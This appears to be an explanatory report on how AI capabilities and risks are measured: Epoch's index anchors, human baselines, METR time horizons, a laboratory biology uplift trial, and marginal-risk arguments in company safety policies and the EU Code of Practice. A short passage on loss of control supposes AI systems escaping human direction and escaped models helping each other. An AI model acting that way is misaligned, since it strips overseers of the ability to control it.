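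The data don't fully determine the scale. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because only the differences matter. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves them unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero point and a unit. Ho and colleagues did this by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

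For the public index, Epoch AI uses two AI models as anchors, which are models or tasks with a fixed value that hold a scale in place. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale traditionally set the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. Every other model's capability then converts by

index = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

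In the paper, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81. With that figure and 2.65 for GPT-5, one unit of capability is worth 20/0.84, or about 23.8 index points. GPT-4, at 1.60, comes out at 125.0. (This is only an illustration, since the live index uses newer data and GPT-5's medium setting.)

Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that index values are meaningful only for comparing models. A score of 150 means that a model is level with GPT-5 on the index, not that it can do any particular job.

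When Epoch adds benchmarks or models, it refits the equation, and old scores can change. Suppose new data shrink the estimated gap between the anchors from 0.84 to 0.80 and leave all other gaps unchanged. The anchors stay at 130 and 150 by definition, but one unit now equals 25 points. A model 0.70 units above GPT-5 would rise from 166.7 to 167.5 without any new test results. GPT-4, which is close to an anchor, would fall by only about 0.3.

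The change in a model's score between editions can be small. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.3, and a later Epoch table gives 142.7. Readers who compare two models should still take both scores from the same edition.

The two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, appear to have no uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the fit produces many plausible sets of capabilities and that Epoch rescales each set so that the anchors score exactly 130 and 150. Any uncertainty about the anchors' capabilities therefore appears in every other model's interval, which describes that model's position relative to the anchors.

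Anchors can be replaced too. At the launch, a reply in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* called keeping the two values a "rough plan", and Epoch AI says it may revisit them as it adds models and benchmarks. If it does, it can convert the old scores with the same kind of formula, as long as it publishes where the old anchors fall on the new scale.

The index also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues found that the equation predicts scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data, but with some consistent errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. These errors are another example of the commutability problem. If Epoch added many programming benchmarks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimated capability would probably rise relative to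 other models'. Because the index fixes its score at 130, the other models' scores would fall instead.

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* keeps the two anchors for a single-axis index, then extends the statistical model to four separate abilities. One reason is that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models. On a single scale, such a benchmark would have to be both easy and hard, so a scale that ranks AI models reasonably well may have no sensible place for a human.

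## When are people the right baseline?

The Epoch Capabilities Index ranks AI models against one another, but many claims about AI concern people. A developer may want to say that its model outperforms virologists, and a government may want to know whether the model would help an amateur make a virus. To test the developer's claim, evaluators give virologists the same questions as the model and use their score as the standard of performance. To answer the government's question, researchers need an uplift trial, which compares people who have AI help with a control group who don't, rather than scoring the model itself.

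Comparing a model's score with experts' scores is a poor substitute for measuring how much the model helps amateurs. A model that outscores virologists on written questions may be of little use to an amateur who can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Amateurs may still learn a great deal from a model that scores below virologists.

### Which people set the standard?

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew up a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines, and used it to assess 115 baselines from evaluations of large general-purpose models. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to reliably measure how models and people differ, even though claims of "super-human" performance are common.

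McCaslin and colleagues cite this review, among other work, in describing problems with human baselines. Evaluators often test too few people, and they sometimes shorten the test for people to save money, which makes human and model scores harder to compare. Some evaluators report that a model scored above the human average without specifying which humans they mean. McCaslin and colleagues therefore propose a standard under which developers would report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how evaluators recruited them, the uncertainty in their scores, and the time, tools and incentives they had. Experts who are rushed or badly paid may score below their ability, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

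An invented example in the standard shows how much these details matter. Fifteen experts average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 70% would beat their average, but 70% is within the interval, so experts in general might do as well. The microbiologists among them average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens and 58.3% on questions about delivering them. A model that scored 70% on both subjects would be slightly below the microbiologists in their own specialty and well above them outside it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. Many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

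How evaluators combine people's results can also change the claim. In each puzzle of the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate puzzles on 407 people from varied professions. Their results support at least four different human baselines.

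| Way of counting | Human result |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts on all candidate grids, including ones later dropped | 62% |
| Successful attempts after the selection of puzzles | 66% |
| Successful attempts, aggregated by puzzle | 75% |
| Puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% |

A model that scored 70% would be better than people by the first two counts and worse by the other two.

The 100% is partly a product of the design, because Chollet and colleagues kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. It is also a group result. Between 2 and 10 people tried each puzzle, and if ten people each have a 66% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two of them will almost always succeed. Similarly, *H-ARC* (2024) found that 98.8% of the puzzles in the original ARC benchmark were solved by at least one of about ten online participants, and notes that the figure would rise further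 with more participants or more attempts.

The group result is the right baseline for claiming that people can solve these puzzles without special training, while the average is right for claiming that a model does better than a typical person. Comparing one model run with the best of ten people holds the model to a much stricter standard. An evaluator could make that comparison fairer by giving the model ten tries as well.

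Even the average human score depends on the test's rules. Chollet and colleagues counted looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds as an attempt, so a participant who looked briefly at a hard puzzle and moved on to an easier one was counted as failing the hard one. Participants earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, and they might have scored higher if they had been paid to persist.

Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between people's scores and their occupation, programming skill or experience with puzzles. For most professional tasks, though, a human baseline depends heavily on who is tested.

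### Human working time as a scale

METR's time horizon measures a task's length by how long people take to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method. METR paid professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do software tasks and timed them. A task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, t is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours.

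METR then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits the curve

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where σ is the S-shaped function used in the Epoch index and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is h. When a task's length equals h, the term in brackets is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%. The horizon does not measure how long the AI works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people.

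The method ignores people who fail, and on the longer tasks only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. Suppose two more people tried the 2-hour task above and gave up. Its length would still be 2 hours, even though two of the five people failed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this makes hard tasks look too short, which understates what models can do. They left the failures out because their pay scheme rewarded success and speed, so contractors who were stuck could earn more by giving up and starting another task.

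When Kwa and colleagues calculated the human participants' time horizon the same way as the AI models', it was only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid the participants for up to 8 hours per task. On this measure, OpenAI's o3 had already overtaken them, with a horizon of about 110 minutes in the same paper. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because of the pay scheme.

The choice of people matters even more. Kwa and colleagues gave a few real problems from METR's own code to both the staff who maintained it and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, so a model with a 50% chance of solving it would have a horizon of 5 minutes by the maintainer's time and 81 minutes by the contractor's. The success rates of three AI models fitted the contractors' times better. METR's time horizons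 are therefore best read as the time a skilled newcomer would need, and a company considering replacing an experienced employee should expect less from a model than its horizon suggests.

The scale is weakest at the top, where it matters most for new models. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks it rated at eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the other 26. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729. METR calculated this interval by resampling the tasks and the model's runs, so it does not account for any error shared across the estimated times. If METR had overestimated the length of all the long tasks, the horizons of the strongest models would also be too long.

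Measuring these times is expensive. If five professionals each work 40 hours on a task at $100 an hour, the measurement costs $20,000, and some of them will fail. *BRIDGE* (2026) tries to avoid this cost by estimating tasks' difficulty from AI models' results, then converting difficulty to human time using tasks whose times are known. This could fill gaps cheaply, but if a new task is easy for people and hard for AI models, the method will overestimate how long people take. It therefore can't replace human measurements where people and models differ most.

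Equal ratios of human time also don't represent equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons have grown tenfold.

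Some of METR's human baselines also include AI help. METR barred AI tools for most of the longer tasks and discarded attempts that used them, but it allowed the tools in RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks. The pass mark in RE-Bench was people's average score after about eight hours, so an AI agent may have to match a person who is using AI.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A high score on a biology test doesn't show that a model would help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether AI helps beginners there. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour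 sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

The five tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success in three of them: keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth, assembling DNA, and producing a virus used to carry genes into cells. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from, but the participants inevitably knew whether they had AI.

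Four of the 77 people who had AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial found no benefit, but the result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter to 2.6 times as likely.

Results on parts of the work were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group.

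After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. This analysis is better evidence about small effects than the main outcome because it uses more of the data. But they chose it after seeing how few people had finished, so it calls for more caution than a planned analysis.

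The trial had little statistical power because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% of the control group did. At that rate, they calculate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 17%, and this is still below the conventional 80% power.

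A drug regulator would ask whether the trial had assay sensitivity, meaning the ability to detect a real effect. A third group with an expert tutor could have served as a positive control. If 40% of tutored novices had completed the core tasks, the AI group's 5.2% would be much stronger evidence that these models gave novices little help.

Tests on a computer can give a very different impression of the same generation of models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a study in which 57 novices doing biology tasks on a computer were 4.16 times as accurate with AI. That ratio is hard to compare with 1.42, because it could describe a rise from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%. But the physical work probably accounts for part of the gap. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single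 AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle cells better than text does.

### What can a null result from 2025 show about newer models?

The trial is evidence that high scores on biology benchmarks in mid-2025 did not translate into a large advantage for novices in the laboratory. It can't set an upper limit on the advantage from models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk from frontier AI.

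The records of how participants used AI give some indication of which results might change. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, so more accurate models could help more with that task. Better text may do less for people who lack manual skill, though models that can interpret live video might help them. The participants were also not expert users of AI, and two in five of those given AI never uploaded an image to a model. Yet those who used AI more did no better in the cell-growing task, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped.

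A new trial would also need its own control group, because a gap between its AI group and the 6.6% from 2025 could come from better students, clearer instructions or more useful videos. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) warns against treating a single uplift study as a baseline measurement of AI systems in general, because the systems change so quickly.

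The AI can change during a trial. Hong and colleagues' AI group gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the result reflects a mixture of models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the versions so that the cause of any difference is clear. But with fixed versions, the eight-week trial would not have tested the newest models available by its end.

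### When the control group uses AI

Control groups with "internet only" access used to have no AI help, but search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so ordinary internet access includes some. Hong and colleagues used firewalls to block these summaries and all known AI tools. In a survey at the end, 4 of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasional use of AI. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

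Heavier use of AI by the control group would hide part of the effect. Suppose 30% of people succeed without AI and 50% with it. If three in ten members of the control group secretly use AI as effectively as the AI group does, the control group's success rate rises to

0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 50% = 36%

The trial would then measure an effect of 14 points instead of 20. Researchers could partly correct for this if they knew who had used AI, but people may not admit to breaking the rules or may not realise that reading a search summary counts as using AI.

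Researchers can block websites in a laboratory for eight weeks, but taking AI away from people who use it in their jobs is much harder. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials. According to the guidelines for such trials, the recurring problems they described included changing user baselines and large differences in participants' skill with AI.

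METR's trials with software developers show how quickly an AI-free control can become impractical. The first ran from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers (16, according to Fortune). They listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%).

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, METR (2026) announced that it would redesign the trial because the results were unreliable. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more), with both intervals including zero.

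The main problem was that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. It would save 30% over all ten. If the developer submits only the first six, even a perfectly run experiment will find a saving of 10%.

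METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Based on interviews and surveys, METR believes rising expectations of AI were the main cause, but the trial can't separate the two causes. Some developers failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

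METR thinks its estimates are probably too low and that AI sped up these developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The direction of the main bias supports this, since the missing developers and tasks are those for which people expected AI to help most. But those expectations may be wrong, as METR notes that developers' own estimates of their speedup can be quite unreliable. Progress in AI also may not explain all of the change from 19% slower to 18% faster, because only 10 of the original 16 developers returned and the pay had changed.

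METR is considering several other designs. People might agree to work without AI for a few days if the experiments were short, intensive and better paid. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, though the tasks would be less like their real work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for all their tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more might refuse to join, and the comparison would be less precise.

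### No AI, or the AI people already have?

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that many developers' capability thresholds refer to increases in human ability without specifying whether the people in the baseline already use AI. The size of the increase can depend heavily on this. Suppose 10% of novices complete a task without AI, 18% with the AI tools they already have, and 22% with a new model. The increase is 12 percentage points over the baseline without AI, but only 4 over the baseline with existing tools.

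Comparison with an AI-free control group measures everything that AI contributes. Researchers can also repeat the comparison in later years, and the results will mean roughly the same thing, although the internet changes and more of its pages come from AI. If existing tools were the only baseline, a series of models could each add 4 points without looking alarming, which is the "ratcheting" that McCaslin and colleagues warn about. Using an AI-free group also requires fewer participants, because larger differences are easier to detect. By the 2.8-standard-error rule, detecting the rise from 10% to 22% takes about 140 people in each group, while detecting the rise from 18% to 22% takes about 1,560, roughly 20 times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

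The argument for letting the control group use existing AI is that most people would use it in practice. If a new model is not released, novices will keep using older models rather than go back to books and search engines from 2021, so 4 points is the better estimate of what the release changes. This design also avoids most of METR's difficulties, since nobody has to give up their tools. A professional who has used AI every day for two years may be out of practice without it, so comparing against an AI-free group could make AI look more helpful than it would have been to the same person before they started using it.

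A trial with three groups answers both questions, much as a drug trial can include a placebo and an established medicine. Researchers would compare the new model with no AI and with existing tools, and could report the 12 points and the 4 separately. For laboratory biology this still seems feasible, because Hong and colleagues found novices who would work without AI and a building where they could enforce it. The obstacle is the number of people needed for the smaller comparison. (Which of the two figures should decide a release is a question of policy.)

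In software development, a control group without AI may soon include only people unusually willing to work without it. Researchers could instead give the control group the same open-weight model and tools in every trial. This design would not measure the total effect of AI, but it would limit baseline drift. Developers might eventually refuse to use an old model too, though probably later than they would refuse to work without AI.

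## Which baseline should decide whether a model's risk is acceptable?

Suppose 50 people a year attempt a dangerous biological task. At the success rates in the last example, 5 would succeed without AI, 9 with the AI tools they already have, and 11 with a new model. Absolute risk is the total risk, here 11 successes a year with the new model. Marginal risk is the difference from a baseline, so the new model's marginal risk is 6 successes a year compared with no AI, but only 2 compared with existing AI tools.

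If a company tolerates at most 3 extra successes a year, it could release the model on one baseline and not on the other. No experiment can settle which baseline to use, because both figures are correct.

### Baselines before and after AI

Alaga and Chen (2025) named the pre-AI and post-AI baselines in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming that people have only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the available models that enable the most risk. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. They warn that under a post-AI baseline, each new model may appear to add little risk while the total risk from all models becomes unacceptable.

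A baseline set in 2023 includes some AI, since OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. But it stays fixed, whereas a post-AI baseline rises whenever anyone releases a more dangerous model. As in uplift trials, though, comparing a model with existing AI gives a better estimate of what its release changes.

### Competitors in companies' safety policies

The most disputed version of the post-AI baseline is a competitor's model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reviewed AI developers' safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities developers consider dangerous and the safeguards they will apply. Thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025, and at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

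The table summarises those six. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its row follows the version of July 2026.

| Company | How other models affect its decisions | Date of text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It may justify going ahead partly by the risks that other developers' models pose anyway | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | It may reduce safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | April 2025 |
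| Google DeepMind | It may adjust security if a model is no more capable than public models with weaker security | September 2025 |
| Meta | A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if the harm would not occur without that particular model | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models | February 2025 |
| Amazon | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models | February 2025 |

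If two companies release models that could each enable the same attack, the attack doesn't depend on either one, so Meta's test, read literally, would put neither model over the threshold. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

OpenAI added its clause in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it at the time. To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has released such a model without comparable safeguards, and must judge that reducing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most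 serious risks.

The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer limits a race to the bottom, because two companies that both follow it can't keep undercutting each other. But the minimum still depends on the least careful company. If that company blocks 60% of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 95%, this condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 61%.

### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it broadened the exception. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the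 US government to regulate.

These early versions also committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with what it calls a comprehensive rewrite (Anthropic, 2026). The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others with weak protections continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

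Anthropic's policy now includes a procedure for arguments from marginal risk. The procedure applies when Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other developers pose. Anthropic must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

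Anthropic uses a different baseline to judge whether a model is dangerous. One of its thresholds concerns models that could replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon if it had only the best AI models of 2023. Because this baseline is fixed, a rival's release can't make a dangerous model look harmless on this threshold, though it can still affect what Anthropic does about the danger. Anthropic also promises to analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to acknowledge when that risk is significant even if its own marginal contribution is small.

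Some of Anthropic's commitments set stricter standards for it depending on where its competitors stand. These apply mainly to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic clearly leads with such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. It does not commit to delaying if a competitor has such a model and weak safeguards, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

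Critics see this as a retreat. One commenter in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive" and argued that Anthropic could have made the original policy conditional if that was what it intended.

### The argument for relaxing safeguards

A company that relaxes its safeguards because of a competitor assumes that the competitor's model has the same dangerous capability, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would therefore add little risk. Williams and colleagues dispute all three assumptions.

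Companies find it hard to assess their own models' capabilities, and harder to assess a competitor's. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. A competitor's published results may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on a different test. If a company overestimates a competitor's model, it may relax its safeguards even though no other model is as dangerous as its own.

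A competitor's safeguards are harder still to assess. Developers keep some of them secret, and outsiders can't detect them all from the model's behaviour. Two developers may also use different techniques that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards, and that commercial pressure may bias them towards underrating a competitor's.

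These objections are weaker when the competitor's model is open-weight, because a company can test it directly and knows that users can remove its refusals. For closed models, some of the missing evidence could come from government testers or from companies testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

Even a developer that knows everything about a competitor's model may add considerable risk by relaxing its own safeguards. For deliberate misuse, the added risk is small only if attackers know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions doubtful and the last unlikely, citing research by Jones and colleagues on how attackers can combine models.

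Suppose 1,000 people want help with a cyberattack, and 300 of them find an unprotected open model and manage to run it. The other 700 know only a popular chatbot, which refuses. If the chatbot's developer removes the safeguards because the capability is "already available", up to 700 more people get help.

Accidental harm depends even more on the number of users. Suppose a competitor's chatbot gives seriously harmful health advice to 1 in 10,000 of its million users, or 100 people. If a company with 10 million users relaxes its safeguards until its chatbot is equally bad, it harms 1,000 people. The two products are then equally risky per user, but together they harm 1,100 people, eleven times as many as the competitor's chatbot alone.

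### Do the risks overlap or add up?

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether the competitor's model and one's own would cause the same harm or separate harms. If an attacker needs only one model and can use either equally well, the second adds nothing. If the models cause harm independently, the added risk is

marginal risk = p × (1 − R)

where p is the chance that one's own model causes a catastrophe and R is the chance that somebody else's does. The factor 1 − R appears because a model makes a difference to whether a catastrophe happens only if no other model causes one.

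The LessWrong post *Marginal risk is BS* compares AI developers to laboratories that make viruses more dangerous for research. In its example, one laboratory has such poor security that it has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic each month. If ten other laboratories are equally careless, the chance that at least one of them causes a pandemic in a given month is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The first laboratory then adds 1% × (1 − 0.096), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the others' carelessness hardly reduces its marginal risk.

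A developer's marginal risk is far smaller than the total risk only when disaster is already likely. One commenter on *Marginal risk is BS* argued that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. The reply gives the example of three developers with independent risks of 80% each. Their combined risk is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and without one of them it would be 96%. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. This measure makes a developer look safer as the others become more dangerous.

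When risks overlap, the marginal risks can add up to zero even though the harm is certain. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims, especially if they recognised a risk, introduced safeguards and then weakened them because a competitor had weakened its own.

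Williams and colleagues think risks are especially likely to add up for loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction. If two models each carry a 1% chance of such an event, together they carry a nearly 2% chance, and more if escaped models help each other. A marginal-risk argument that works for the misuse of an open model may therefore fail for loss of control, even for the same two models.

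### Biocreep

Drug researchers use the term "biocreep" for what can happen when the baseline moves with each comparison. It can arise in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than an established one by no more than a margin set in advance. Researchers often choose this design when giving patients a placebo would be unethical. The new treatment passes if the confidence interval for the difference rules out a loss as large as the margin.

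Suppose an established antibiotic cures 80% of patients, 50% would recover without treatment, and the margin is 10 percentage points. A new drug that cures 75% is worse, but with about 1,100 patients in each group it would pass its trial about 80% of the time. Researchers might then compare the next drug with this one, which can lead to a gradual loss of effectiveness called biocreep. If each new drug's cure rate is 5 points lower than the last, the sixth cures 50%, the same as no treatment, even though all six could have passed their trials.

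Researchers can prevent biocreep by comparing each new drug with the best established one. Under ICH's E10 guideline, the margin by which the new drug may be worse also can't exceed the smallest effect that the established drug would reliably have over a placebo.

McCaslin and colleagues warn of the same process, "ratcheting," in AI models. Suppose 10% of novices complete a dangerous task without AI, and developers accept any release that raises this rate by no more than 3 percentage points over the previous release.

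| Release | Novices who succeed | Rise over the previous release | Rise over the original 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Second | 16% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Third | 19% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Fourth | 22% | 3 points | 12 points |
| Fifth | 25% | 3 points | 15 points |

All five releases pass, and together they add 15 points. A fixed limit of 5 points above the original 10% would stop the second release. The fixed limit allows any single release to add more, 5 points instead of 3, but it is much stricter over the whole series.

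The releases can come from different companies. Williams and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" effect, in which several companies each judge their own small increase in risk acceptable and nobody notices the total. They report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also warned of "risk creep".

Small steps are also hard to measure. By the 2.8-standard-error rule, reliably detecting a rise from 10% to 13% would take about 1,770 novices in each group, while detecting the full rise to 25% would take about 100. A developer that ran trials with 100 people per group and treated "no significant difference" as "no added risk" could easily pass all five releases. A non-inferiority trial reverses the burden of proof. It has to rule out a loss as large as the margin, which a small, imprecise trial usually fails to do.

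A fixed baseline can mislead too. If governments stockpile vaccines or companies repair their software faster, a 25% success rate among novices may lead to less harm than a 10% rate once did. A limit on what novices can accomplish therefore needs occasional review, but it should be raised because defences have improved, not because another dangerous model has been released.

### Safe reference models in the European Union

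The European Union's guidance on AI law includes a comparison with other models, with conditions that address some of these problems. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter was led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake among others, covers models that pose "systemic" risks, such as helping people make weapons of mass destruction. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the code.

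Under the Code, a company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a "safe reference model". The company makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model may qualify on cyberattack risk but not on biological weapons risk.

A safe reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment. In the second case, the company must have found its risks acceptable and the EU's AI Office must have received a report on it.
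- The company knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models and for any model on which it has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

- After identifying the risks, the company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
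- The new model scores no higher than the reference on every relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk, and the benchmarks must be at least state of the art.
- The company knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

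The company must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference. The Code does not specify the size of this margin, but it would have to be wide if the benchmarks can detect only large differences.

A company with a qualifying model has fewer duties. It does not have to have outside evaluators test the model before release, give them free access afterwards or publish a summary of its report on the model. If all its models qualify, it also does not have to publish a summary of its safety framework. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the updates otherwise required every six months on its most capable models. It must still assess the risks, find them acceptable and explain to the AI Office how the model meets the conditions.

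If the reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable, the company has six months to find another reference or take on the duties it had avoided.

Under the Code, the reference must be a model whose risks are acceptable, whereas a company that invokes a competitor clause points to a model whose safeguards it considers inadequate. A company will also seldom know enough about a competitor's closed model for it to qualify as a reference under the Code.

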